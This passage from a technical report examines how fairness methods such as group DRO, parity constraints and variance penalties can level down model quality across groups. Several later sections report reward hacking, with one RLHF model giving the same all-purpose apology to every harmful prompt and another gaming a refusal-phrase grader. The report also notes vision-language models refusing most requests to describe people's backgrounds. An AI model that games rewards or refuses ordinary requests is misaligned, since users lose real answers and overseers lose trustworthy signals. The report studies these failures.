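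The weights can become very unequal. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, every step updates both, η is 0.1, and the losses stay at M0's 0.20 and 0.60. Each step multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by e^0.04. After 100 steps, A has 1.8 percent of the weight, the same as under the soft minimum with k = 10. After 200 steps, it has 0.03 percent. While the losses stay constant, t steps give the same weights as a soft minimum with k = ηt, so A's weight keeps shrinking as long as the gap lasts.

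Because the weights depend on past losses, A regains weight only when its loss exceeds B's, so training can overshoot and leave A the worst-served group for a while. The convergence proofs allow for such swings by averaging over the whole run. Diana and colleagues pick at random from all the models the run produced. Sagawa and colleagues average the model's parameters, but their proof covers only convex losses. Neither proof covers the final version of a neural network, which is what a developer would usually release.

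### Why the best-served group can lose

Unlike the variance penalty, group DRO never gives a group a negative weight, so it never rewards making A worse off. But A can still end up worse off if the groups need different things from the same parts of the model.

Consider a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1. A's loss is 0.18 + 0.5w², which is lowest at w = 0. B's loss is 0.28 + 0.5(1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 1. If A makes up 80 percent of users, minimizing the average loss gives w = 0.2, where A's loss is 0.20 and B's is 0.60, the same as M0's. A's gradient there is 0.2 and B's is −0.8, and they cancel when multiplied by each group's share of users, 0.8 and 0.2.

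Group DRO increases group B's weight, so the gradients no longer cancel and w starts to rise. The minimax solution is w = 0.6, where both losses are 0.36. B's quality has risen from 0.40 to 0.64, and A's has fallen from 0.80 to 0.64. Group A lost quality because its gradient had too little weight to keep w from rising. This is a trade-off rather than leveling down. The solution is Pareto efficient, so the Pareto condition does not protect A.

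Minimizing the worst group's loss often makes the groups' losses equal. While A is ahead and B can still improve at A's expense, shifting the model slightly further toward B reduces the worst-group loss. With two groups and smoothly varying losses, this process stops only when the losses are equal or when B has the best model it could have. If the losses are equal, the minimax model is itself an equal-loss model and has no advantage over equality. Diana and colleagues found nearly equal errors when they predicted crime rates in American communities. Communities where white residents were the largest group started with the lowest error, 0.005. Under the minimax model, their error was only slightly lower than the worst group's, which was just under 0.02.

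More capacity can remove the conflict. If the model had one weight for A's prompts and another for B's, it could reach losses of 0.18 and 0.28, both better than M0's. A minimax model with the Pareto condition would keep the remaining gap of 0.10, while a parity constraint would raise A's loss to 0.28 without lowering B's. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* proves more generally that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, every group can have its own best predictions if the input reveals which group it comes from. This applies to groups who write in different languages, but a prompt may not reveal that a user prefers short answers, and then a larger model doesn't help.

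The paper's experiment on intensive-care patients shows how far average accuracy can fall when the group can't be identified from the input. The researchers predicted from clinical notes whether patients would die, and defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 89.5 percent but only 19.0 percent for the worst group. The minimax Pareto method raised the worst group to 72.6 percent and lowered the average to 76.2 percent. The method is designed to avoid unnecessary harm, but much of the harm here was necessary to improve the worst group. Because the notes didn't fully determine who would die, correctly predicting more deaths meant wrongly predicting death for more patients who survived.

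Noisy data can make the minimax solution much worse for A. Suppose B's test answers contain so many mistakes that its loss is 0.70 + 0.5(1 − w)². Changing w has the same effect on B's loss as before, but B's loss is now higher than A's at every w, so the minimax solution moves from w = 0.6 to w = 1. This lowers B's loss by only 0.08 and raises A's from 0.36 to 0.68. Regret-based objectives are meant to avoid this by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss it could have, which the developer has to estimate.

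### What finite data do to the guarantee

The proof that a minimax model is no worse than an equal one applies to losses on the training sample. If every group's sample loss is within ε of its true loss, a model that is minimax on the sample can have a true loss of up to c + 2ε for some group, where c is every group's true loss under an equal model. Diana and colleagues show that the possible gap between a group's sample loss and true loss shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of examples, so the smallest group determines the guarantee for every group, even one with millions of examples.

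Large neural networks present a harder problem because they can memorize their training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually pointed to the right answer. In one, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. When the models were trained to convergence, both ordinary training and group DRO fitted almost every example in every group. All the training losses were then close to zero, so group DRO's weighting of the groups made little difference. On the task of recognizing hair color in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy on new images was 41.1 percent with either method.

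Group DRO worked much better when the researchers kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalizing large parameters or stopping early. After tuning both methods, they obtained these accuracies on new data, in percent:

| Task | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
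| Hair color | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

The average fell on every task while the worst group improved, so some better-served groups must have lost accuracy. Their losses were small compared with the worst group's gains. The gains and losses appeared together because a model that can't fit everything has to make trade-offs, and group DRO changes how it makes them.

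Even with these restraints, the smallest group of bird photographs had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size, to give small groups more weight in training. A moderate C raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, but a larger C helped the small groups and hurt the large ones.

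Tuning C or the strength of the other restraints requires separate validation data with enough examples from every group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that tuning group DRO and other methods became unreliable when the validation data had very few minority examples. They also cite independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat specialized methods.

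When groups are very small, their weights can become too uneven. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that a high step size on a small dataset can put nearly all the weight on one hard group. One of its groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans. Its method adds a penalty for unequal weights so that the model keeps learning from the other patients.

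## What happened when equal error rates were imposed on classifiers?

When researchers imposed equal error rates on classifiers, the best-served group usually lost accuracy, and in image recognition the worst-served group often lost accuracy too. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into a few fixed categories, such as cancer or no cancer. Most experiments on equalizing quality have used classifiers because their errors are easy to count for each group.

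### Why equal rates are often low rates

Three parity constraints are common. *Demographic parity* requires a classifier to flag the same share of every group. *Equal opportunity* requires equal *recall*, the share of people with a condition whom the classifier flags. *Equalized odds* requires equal recall and an equal false positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom the classifier flags.

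All three constraints require groups to be equal but don't specify at what level. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, a classifier that flags everybody and one that flags nobody both satisfy demographic parity. In practice, developers choose the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint, and this makes the stronger group worse off. Reversing a borderline decision reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to equalize recall is to reverse borderline decisions in both groups, flagging more people in the weaker group and fewer in the stronger one.

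Suppose a classifier accurately estimates each patient's probability of cancer, so that 90 percent of the patients it scores at 0.90 have cancer. Groups A and B each include 100 patients with cancer.

| Estimated probability | Patients in A | With cancer | Patients in B | With cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80 | 72 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 28 |
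| 0.10 | 60 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Flagging everyone above 0.50 produces the fewest errors, counting missed cancers and false alarms alike. It finds 94 percent of the cancers in A but only 54 percent of those in B. With a separate threshold for each group, the developer has these options, among others:

| Option | Recall for A | Recall for B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.50 | 94% | 54% | 84 |
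| Raise B and lower A | 72% | 72% | 92 |
| Lower A only | 54% | 54% | 104 |
| Raise B only | 94% | 94% | 154 |
| Raise B partway, leave A alone | 94% | 72% | 88 |

Of all the classifiers with equal recall, the one at 72 percent makes the fewest errors. Raising B's recall to 94 percent would mean flagging 110 more patients who each have a 20 percent chance of cancer. That would find 22 cancers but add 88 false alarms, for a net increase of 66 errors. Lowering A's recall to 72 percent misses 22 cancers but avoids 18 false alarms, for a net increase of four.

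The last option finds 22 more cancers than the most accurate equal classifier and makes four fewer errors, but it violates parity. Because the groups have separate thresholds, missing cancers in A does not help B. A developer who insists on equal recall is making the same choice as picking M2 over M3 in the earlier example. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, when the probabilities are accurate, the most accurate way to reach parity is to make the better-off group worse off and the worse-off group better off.

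Equalized odds can do even more harm. At 72 percent recall, the classifier raises false alarms for 10 percent of healthy patients in A and 20 percent in B. Lowering B's rate to 10 percent would mean missing more cancers in B. To equalize the rates while keeping B's recall at 72 percent, the developer would have to give A eight more false alarms without finding any more cancers.

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) measured the effect of thresholds that equalize the odds on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys, including income and employment. The thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. A classifier can gain accuracy by guessing the more common answer, so Tomar also used a measure that gives both answers equal weight. That measure fell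 by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served combination.

The worst-served combination often changed between models, so Tomar also tracked each combination separately. The hardest-hit combination typically lost 7.6 points more than the population, but two ordinary training runs already differed by 5.6 points on this measure. Tomar concludes that the thresholds harmed everyone by similar amounts. But a careful auditor would have rejected most of these models. Of the models in which the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, only 1.7 percent stayed within one point of ordinary accuracy.

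Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. Equalizing each measure improved results on it for the disadvantaged group and worsened them for the advantaged group. Standard fairness reports show only the gap between groups, so a developer relying on them would not have seen the advantaged group's loss.

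Mittelstadt and colleagues name two exceptions to this pattern. In one, the developer can't select a fairer model because they measure the gap on data the model has memorized. In the other, the model can't treat the groups differently because it can't reliably infer who belongs to which. In either case, the gap may shrink while every group becomes worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this more worrying than what they call leveling down, in which at least one disadvantaged group usually benefits. Strictly speaking, making every group worse off is also leveling down, and a particularly harmful kind.

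### Chest X-rays and faces

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found this more harmful outcome in medicine. They trained models on two large public collections of chest X-rays to detect a fracture, a collapsed lung or the absence of any disease, and compared performance by race, sex and age. Four of their methods aimed for equalized odds, and three aimed to improve results for the worst-served group. The simplest alternative was to train on data in which every group appeared equally often.

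Three of the equalizing methods add a penalty to the training loss, and the researchers gradually increased its strength from zero. As they did, no group's overall performance improved, and any gain in recall came with more false alarms. A strong enough penalty closed the gaps between groups in recall and false alarms, but it also made the models much worse at ranking patients correctly, in both the best-served and the worst-served groups.

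None of the methods for helping the worst-served group, including group DRO, significantly outperformed training on balanced data, and two appeared to make the models worse. The experiment doesn't rule out small benefits. The labels were also unreliable. A program generated them from radiologists' reports, and in an earlier evaluation on one of the collections, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for "no finding" was only 54.3 percent. Such errors could distort the gaps between groups, but they are unlikely to explain why every group did worse as the penalty grew. *OxEnsemble* (2025), another paper on medical imaging, cites these results as a reason to require a minimum level of performance for each group instead of parity.

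Penalizing the gap in error rates between groups can make every group worse off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds perfectly. They tested a range of published fairness methods on photographs of celebrities, with men and women as the groups, and averaged the results over 13 facial attributes. Each of these methods lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap shrank because the better-served group lost more.

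Their explanation starts by dividing each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) comes from inconsistent labels, bias (B) from patterns that the model can't represent, and variance (V) from its failure to generalize beyond the particular examples it saw. Leaving aside some weights, the gap between the groups is

|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|.

A small model can't fit all its training data, so noise and bias dominate, and a constraint on training errors can shift errors from one group to the other. A large image model fits its training photographs almost perfectly, so noise and bias nearly vanish and the gap on new photographs is approximately |V_A − V_B|. Both groups' training errors are already near zero, and so nearly equal, which leaves the constraint almost nothing to correct. The constraint may still disrupt training enough to make the model worse overall, which can narrow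 the gap by accident. For the same reason, group DRO lost its effect on memorized data in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

If poor generalization is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend similar photographs that shared a label into new faces. With 10,000 original photographs, the new faces raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 85.68 to 85.93 percent and average accuracy from 89.41 to 89.57 percent, but the gap in recall grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points.

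When the researchers divided people by both sex and the attribute in question, the gains were larger but now came with a loss of accuracy elsewhere. With 160,000 photographs and extra images for whichever of the four groups was doing worst, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent. Average accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent, so accuracy must have fallen for at least one better-served group.

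### How much balanced data can do

Equalizing the amount of data from each group is much simpler than equalizing errors, and for the worst-served group it has often worked about as well as specialized methods. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the data. One draws examples from small groups more often, and the other discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The groups are combinations such as blond men, or toxic comments that mention someone's identity. The results below are the worst group's accuracy on new data, in percent.

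| Method | Hair color | Birds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Drawing small groups more often | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding examples | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead over balancing comes entirely from the sentence pairs. On the other three tasks, discarding examples has a slightly higher average. On the bird task, discarding left only 224 of the 4,795 training photographs but still produced the best result. So few photographs were probably enough because the network had already been trained on a large general collection of images. Both ways of balancing groups raised the worst group's accuracy on all four tasks, but the paper doesn't report what happened to the best-served group. Discarding examples to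 balance the answer categories instead of the groups lowered the worst group's average accuracy from 73.5 to 69.6 percent.

Ordinary training also did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy on the worst group of birds was only 63.7 percent. One likely reason is that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose every model's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy. When they made this choice without group labels, average worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. Group labels for a modest validation set may therefore matter more than the training objective.

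### Fairness without harm in 2026

In the broadest recent comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested whether 13 methods could narrow the gap between two groups without leaving either group worse off than under ordinary training. They used seven image datasets, mostly of faces and skin conditions. They tried 100 to 200 settings for each combination of method and dataset, and they tuned the ordinary model carefully too.

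For each combination, they used validation data to select a model, preferring models that improved results for both groups, and then checked it on new data. The table shows how many datasets had each outcome.

| Method | Both groups better | Worse-served up, better-served down | Both groups worse | Better-served up, worse-served down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image changes (RandAugment) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
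| Contrastive learning (FSCL) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Gap penalty (GapReg) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All 13 methods | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

The most common outcome was that both groups became worse off, and a trade-off between them was the least common. On the celebrity photographs, the gap penalty narrowed the difference in accuracy from 6.76 to 5.90 points, but the better-served group lost about 1.5 points and the worse-served group about 0.6. Many of the differences behind these counts are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the counts overstate how certain the harm was. They still give little support to the idea that these methods usually help the worse-served group at the expense of the better-served one.

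Success on validation data was also a poor predictor of success in the final test. A method called Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a model on balanced data, improved performance for both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the final test.

RandAugment did best without using any information about groups. It rotates, shifts and otherwise alters the training images at random, so the model trains on more varied examples. Tan and colleagues describe its gains in parity as consistent, but the accuracy gap widened on five of the seven datasets. On one set of skin images, the worst-served group's average score stayed about the same, so the improvement for both groups was sometimes slight.

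Tan and colleagues also used the benchmark to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They tested the models as released, without training them to equalize anything. Average accuracy was 68.2 percent for the smallest LLaVA-1.6 model and 70.8 percent for the largest, while the average gap between groups was 3.9 and 7.3 points. Both groups improved on average, but the better-served group improved more. In the Gemma 3 family, by contrast, the gap fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may be different in current models.

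Tan and colleagues tested two bias-reduction methods on CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions. On the celebrity photographs, one of the methods, SFID, cut the accuracy gap between the two groups from 16.0 to 13.7 points. Accuracy fell from 83.4 to 80.1 percent for the better-served group and from 67.4 to 66.4 percent for the worse-served group, although the smaller decline is close to the variation between runs. Pretraining on a much larger dataset had not removed the tendency to level down.

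A different approach is to correct the worst-served group directly. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds, in each training batch, the group whose sick patients get the lowest scores and the group whose healthy patients get the highest. A penalty then pushes those patients' scores away from the scores of patients with the opposite diagnosis. The penalty does not directly reward worse predictions for the best-served group.

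Their measure of disparity compares the lowest and highest group rates:

1 − ½ [(lowest recall / highest recall) + (lowest false positive rate / highest false positive rate)].

The new method reduced disparity, averaged over age, race and sex, from 0.354 to 0.226 on eye scans and from 0.254 to 0.127 on chest X-rays. With Group DRO, disparity was 0.323 and 0.163. The new method lowered the overall area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, by only 0.006 on eye scans and 0.007 on chest X-rays.

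These ratios don't show whether the worst-served group gained or the best-served group lost. If the lowest recall is 0.60 and the highest is 0.80, their ratio is 0.75. Raising the lowest to 0.72 improves the ratio to 0.90, and so does cutting the highest to 0.67. Kurian and colleagues say their method doesn't help one group at another's expense, but they don't publish the rates for each group that would confirm this. The small change in overall ranking makes a large loss for everyone unlikely, but the best-served group could still have lost.

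### What applies to an assistant

Limiting the gap between groups without also setting the level they receive can cause harm outside classification too. An online platform that must show an ad to men and women equally often can comply by showing it to fewer men. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), this was the platform's best response when other advertisers competed much harder for women's attention. Women saw the ad as often as before, so neither group gained. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of views constant prevented this.

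Equalizing may also have made people worse off in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences in who sees ads for opportunities such as housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences but made the ads more expensive, which reduced people's exposure to them. A developer who targets only the gap in an assistant's answer quality likewise risks narrowing the gap while making users worse off.

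A classifier makes yes-or-no decisions, and a developer can lower its threshold for B without changing the threshold for A, so A's loss was clearly unnecessary. However, a developer can't adjust the quality of an assistant's explanations separately for each group in this way, because all groups share the assistant's weights. This makes it harder to classify the same loss as leveling down.

Refusals are an exception, because an assistant either answers a request or declines it. If it refuses 4 percent of harmless requests from group A and 11 percent from group B, the developer can equalize the rates by refusing more of A's harmless requests. The cancer classifier example applies almost directly, with a wrongly refused request in place of a missed cancer.

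Zietlow and colleagues' explanation applies only when a model nearly memorizes its training data. That can happen when a developer fine-tunes an assistant repeatedly on a small set of examples. It is less likely in pretraining, where the model usually sees most documents only a few times, or in preference training, where people disagree about the best answer, so the loss can't easily reach zero. In those settings training losses still differ between groups, so penalizing the differences may shift quality from one group to another instead of merely degrading the model.

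There is some direct evidence that gaps persist in free-form answers. Tan and colleagues asked the vision-language models to describe photographs in their own words, then sorted the descriptions into categories by keyword. As before, larger models were often more accurate without having smaller gaps. But when asked to describe a person's ethnic and cultural background, the two Llama 3.2 models refused 81 and 95 percent of the time, leaving too few answers to compare the groups.

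## Does penalizing variance across domains lift the weak or lower the strong?

Penalizing the variance of quality across domains can lift the weak domains or lower the strong ones. Such penalties have worked best where high scores came from a shortcut or a flaw in the reward model, so lowering them did users little harm. Where the high scores were probably genuine, the same kind of penalty made models worse on average. The evidence on which domains gained and which lost is indirect, because the two papers that tested these penalties most directly on language models don't report separate results for strong and weak domains.

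### Why equal losses might be a good sign

Fairness researchers want equal losses for their own sake, but Krueger and colleagues, who introduced V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, treat them as a means to a model that works in new domains. A model that relies on the causes of the right answer should do about equally well wherever those causes operate. A shortcut works better in some domains than in others, so unequal losses may be a sign that the model is using one. *Invariant learning* is the search for models that avoid such shortcuts.

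Their clearest example is Colored MNIST, in which a model sees a red or green handwritten digit and must decide whether it is 5 or higher. Color alone gives the right answer 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training domains, but only 10 percent of the time in the test domain, where the correlation reverses. Shape alone is right at most 75 percent of the time in any domain, because some labels are deliberately wrong. Ordinary training reached 87.4 percent accuracy in the training domains and 17.1 percent in the test domain. V-REx reached 71.5 and 68.7 percent.

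On the training domains alone, this would count as leveling down. Switching from color to shape lowers the best available accuracy from 90 to 75 percent in one domain and from 80 to 75 percent in the other, so even the worse-served domain becomes worse off. Only a domain absent from training benefits. A worst-group objective doesn't favor this switch, because it lowers accuracy in the worse-served training domain, and minimizing the worst training loss produced a test accuracy of only 22.3 percent.

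Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal losses across domains lead a model to the true causes of the answer, but only under strong conditions: the model observes all the causes, the domains differ only through changes to the inputs, and the answer is equally predictable for every input. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) still found the theory behind V-REx inadequate and proposed a slightly different penalty with a rule for setting its strength.

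The practical advantage is also fragile. On DomainBed, a benchmark for generalizing to new domains, Krueger and colleagues chose each model's settings using only the training domains, as a developer would have to. V-REx scored 52.1 percent on a version of Colored MNIST, compared with 52.0 percent for ordinary training. On three image collections, the two methods differed by at most 0.8 points, and V-REx was not always ahead.

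The condition about predictability is the hardest for an assistant to meet. Questions in law may be harder than questions in mathematics, or have less settled answers, so a model that used no shortcuts would still have unequal losses. The argument for invariance is more convincing when the "domains" are different wordings of one request, because the right response stays the same.

### The first variance penalty in RLHF

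Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, were to their knowledge the first to bring this idea into reinforcement learning. They argue that ordinary RLHF leads the model to concentrate on data where reward comes easily and neglect harder data. The model may also earn that easy reward without answering well. Zheng's conference slides describe a model that had learned to answer every harmful prompt with the same apology for not understanding the question. It also gave this apology to someone who asked about eating a peanut butter sandwich near a colleague with an allergy.

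The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They had no group labels, so their method has to find the groups during training:

1. PPO already trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The researchers give it an extra output that sorts answers into two groups, and they train that output to make the variance between the groups' average rewards as large as possible.
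2. They train the assistant to maximize its average reward minus β times this variance.
3. They alternate between the two, so the groups change as the assistant changes.

The resulting groups are roughly the answers that currently earn high rewards and those that earn low ones, rather than sets of users or subject areas. Two answers to the same prompt can fall into different groups. Shrinking the gap between the groups makes rewards more even across answers, but it may not help any particular set of people.

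The method also adapts the KL penalty, which limits how far the assistant moves from its starting point. The reward for an answer becomes

r(x, y) − η · p(high | x, y) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where η is the usual strength of the penalty and p(high | x, y) is the probability that the answer belongs to the high-reward group. Answers in that group keep most of the usual restraint, while answers in the other group lose most of it. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the easy group never faces more restraint than it would under an ordinary penalty with the same η. This part of the method therefore tries to help the weak by giving the model more freedom on hard data, and it puts no extra brake on the strong.

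GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of ordinary RLHF (PPO with the usual KL penalty). The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the new method won minus the percentage it lost.

| Version | Harmful prompts | Requests for help | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, β = 0.01 | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Without the variance penalty | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
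| Full method, β = 0.05 | +10.0 | +18.5 | −1.9 |
| Full method, β = 0.1 | +11.4 | +19.6 | +1.1 |
| Full method, β = 1 | −9.5 | +10.4 | −9.6 |

Human judges favored the full method by similar margins: 12.9, 17.7 and 16.9 points. Most of the improvement came from the variance penalty. Group DRO, using the same way of finding groups, also beat ordinary RLHF, but by only 9.3, 7.3 and 3.1 points. The full method did less well against direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred each about equally often.

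The paper's significance tests add little because they check whether wins, ties and losses are equally common. A method that tied most comparisons and won as many as it lost would count as significantly different.

The claim about generalization has some support. When the researchers switched to news articles, which were unlike the forum posts used in training, the share of summaries that lost to PPO without a KL penalty fell from 32.2 to 12.8 percent.

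The penalty helped only when it was weak. At β = 1, the method lost to ordinary RLHF on two of the three tasks. This may be because the penalty can reward leveling down. With two groups of equal size, it does so when the gap between them exceeds 1/β. The researchers clipped reward scores at 5 in either direction, so if group averages are on that scale, no gap can exceed 10. The threshold is 100 at β = 0.01, so the penalty could never have rewarded making the easy group worse. At β = 1, any gap above 1 would have been enough. But the paper's formula adds up returns over every token (a word or part of one) in an answer, which could make the gaps much larger, so the match between the threshold and the results may be a coincidence.

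It is also unclear whether the easy group lost anything. Zheng and colleagues plot both groups' rewards during training, and the gap is narrower with the penalty, but they don't publish numbers for each group. Pure leveling down is unlikely, since judges preferred the penalized model's answers overall, but the easy group's reward may still have fallen. The penalty acts on reward, not on the quality users get, so if the model had been earning that reward with answers like the all-purpose apology, the fall would have left users better off.

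### When the best scores are the reliable ones

Wang, Yao and colleagues, whose theorem about leveling down extends the threshold to models with shared weights, studied a case in which the high scores are more trustworthy than the low ones. A model may refuse a harmful request when it is asked plainly but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play. They wanted the model's behavior to depend on what the person is asking for, regardless of the wording.

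The researchers wrote several prompts for each underlying request. Some were *anchors*, whose answers could be checked, and the others were *open variants*, whose free-form answers another copy of the model usually had to grade during training. The open variants were harmful requests in common jailbreak templates for safety, dilemmas under uncertainty for moral reasoning, and school word problems for mathematics. The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on all three subjects together for 3,000 steps.

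They compared plain GRPO with GRPO plus V-REx, which penalizes the variance across all the prompts for a request, and with GRPO plus their own method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). In the table, "new" prompts come from different generating models and prompt-writing procedures than the training prompts. The figures are accuracies in percent, and GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
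|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar prompts | 96.92 | 82.15 | 98.46 |
| Moral reasoning, familiar prompts | 75.39 | 58.20 | 85.51 |
| Mathematics, familiar prompts | 93.81 | 93.02 | 93.64 |
| Safety, new prompts | 73.04 | 62.25 | 88.24 |
| Moral reasoning, new prompts | 62.68 | 53.12 | 80.70 |
| Mathematics, new prompts | 82.30 | 83.19 | 88.49 |

V-REx made the model much worse at safety and moral reasoning and barely changed its mathematics. It also failed to make the model more consistent, which was its purpose. On familiar safety prompts, the share of requests for which the model got every version right fell from 71.15 to 35.40 percent. V-REx did similar damage when GSPO, a related algorithm, replaced GRPO.

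Wang and colleagues conclude that V-REx narrowed the gap by pulling the anchors down toward the open variants. They explain the mathematics result by noting that a program can check most of those answers, including the open-ended ones, which leaves little difference in reliability for the penalty to act on. The explanation is reasonable, but the results don't confirm it, because every accuracy in the table averages anchors and open variants, and the paper never reports the anchors separately.

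The averages rule out an even trade-off on familiar safety prompts. Plain GRPO was only 3.08 points short of perfect there, so gains on some prompts could have raised the average by no more than that. Since the average fell by 14.77 points, total losses must have been almost six times total gains, or more. Those losses could have fallen on the anchors, the open variants or both. If the model that graded open-ended answers in training scored them too high, the open variants may have had higher rewards than the anchors, and V-REx would then have pushed down the open variants instead.

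The V-REx penalty may also have been too weak to reward leveling down at all. Total rewards ran from −2.0 to 3.75, so the gap between two kinds of prompt could not exceed 5.75. With two kinds of prompt, V-REx can reward making the better one worse only if λ is above 0.17, and with many kinds, only if it is above about 0.09. Wang and colleagues don't state the λ they used for V-REx. For AIR they used 0.0008, which is less than a hundredth of either threshold. If they used the same value for V-REx, their explanation can't be right under their own formulas.

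But the formulas alone can't explain AIR's results. With a λ of 0.0008, AIR's penalty would strengthen the push to improve open-ended answers by less than 2 percent, even at the largest possible gap, which seems too little to raise accuracy on new safety prompts by 15 points. The code may weight the penalty more heavily than the formulas suggest, perhaps by summing it over all the tokens in an answer. If so, the published numbers aren't enough to work out whether V-REx passed the threshold. The researchers also show how AIR's results vary with λ but not how V-REx's do, so a poorly chosen λ could explain much of V-REx's failure.

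### What the stop-gradient changes

AIR is the remedy that holds the anchors fixed when computing the gradient of the penalty, an operation that programmers call a *stop-gradient*. For each request, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes three answers to each of several prompts, including both anchors and open variants.
2. The method averages the anchors' rewards and subtracts the average reward of each open variant, which gives a difference Δ.
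3. For each open-ended answer y with reward r, the method adds λ · Δ · r · log π(y) to the quantity that training maximizes. Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to that answer.

Training makes an open variant's well-rewarded answers more likely when the variant does worse than the anchors (Δ is positive) and less likely when it does better (Δ is negative). AIR therefore also lowers the strong when they are open variants. Wang and colleagues accept this because they assume that an open-ended score above the anchors' is spurious.

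They tested this assumption in an extreme case by replacing the grader for open-ended answers with a program that gave full reward to any answer containing a refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry." Plain GRPO soon earned nearly full reward, but a stricter judge rated its answers poorly. The model trained with AIR also earned nearly full reward, but the stricter judge rated its answers much better, so the anchors can correct a reward that is almost worthless.

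With an ordinary grader, though, a model can deserve a high open-ended score. In the safety task, the grader gave 2.50 points to a refusal that also offered constructive help and 1.25 to a plain refusal. A model that learned to give unusually helpful refusals could score above its anchors, and AIR would then push it away from those refusals.

AIR's results are still strong. On new safety prompts, the share of requests that the model handled correctly in every version rose from 13.73 to 60.78 percent, and on new moral prompts from 14.71 to 47.79 percent. With AIR added to GRPO, results fell only on familiar mathematics, by less than a point. With AIR added to GSPO, accuracy on new mathematics prompts fell from 87.61 to 86.28 percent, and the share the model got right in every version fell from 54.87 to 51.33 percent. The model also averaged 98.46 percent on familiar safety prompts, so it had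 little room to do badly on the anchors. If anchors were half of those prompts, it got at least 96.9 percent of them right.

The experiment doesn't isolate the stop-gradient as the cause. AIR also measures the gap differently from V-REx, and it may have used a different λ. Running AIR with and without the stop-gradient at the same λ and reporting the anchors separately would show how much of the benefit came from protecting them.

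### Balancing criteria within one answer

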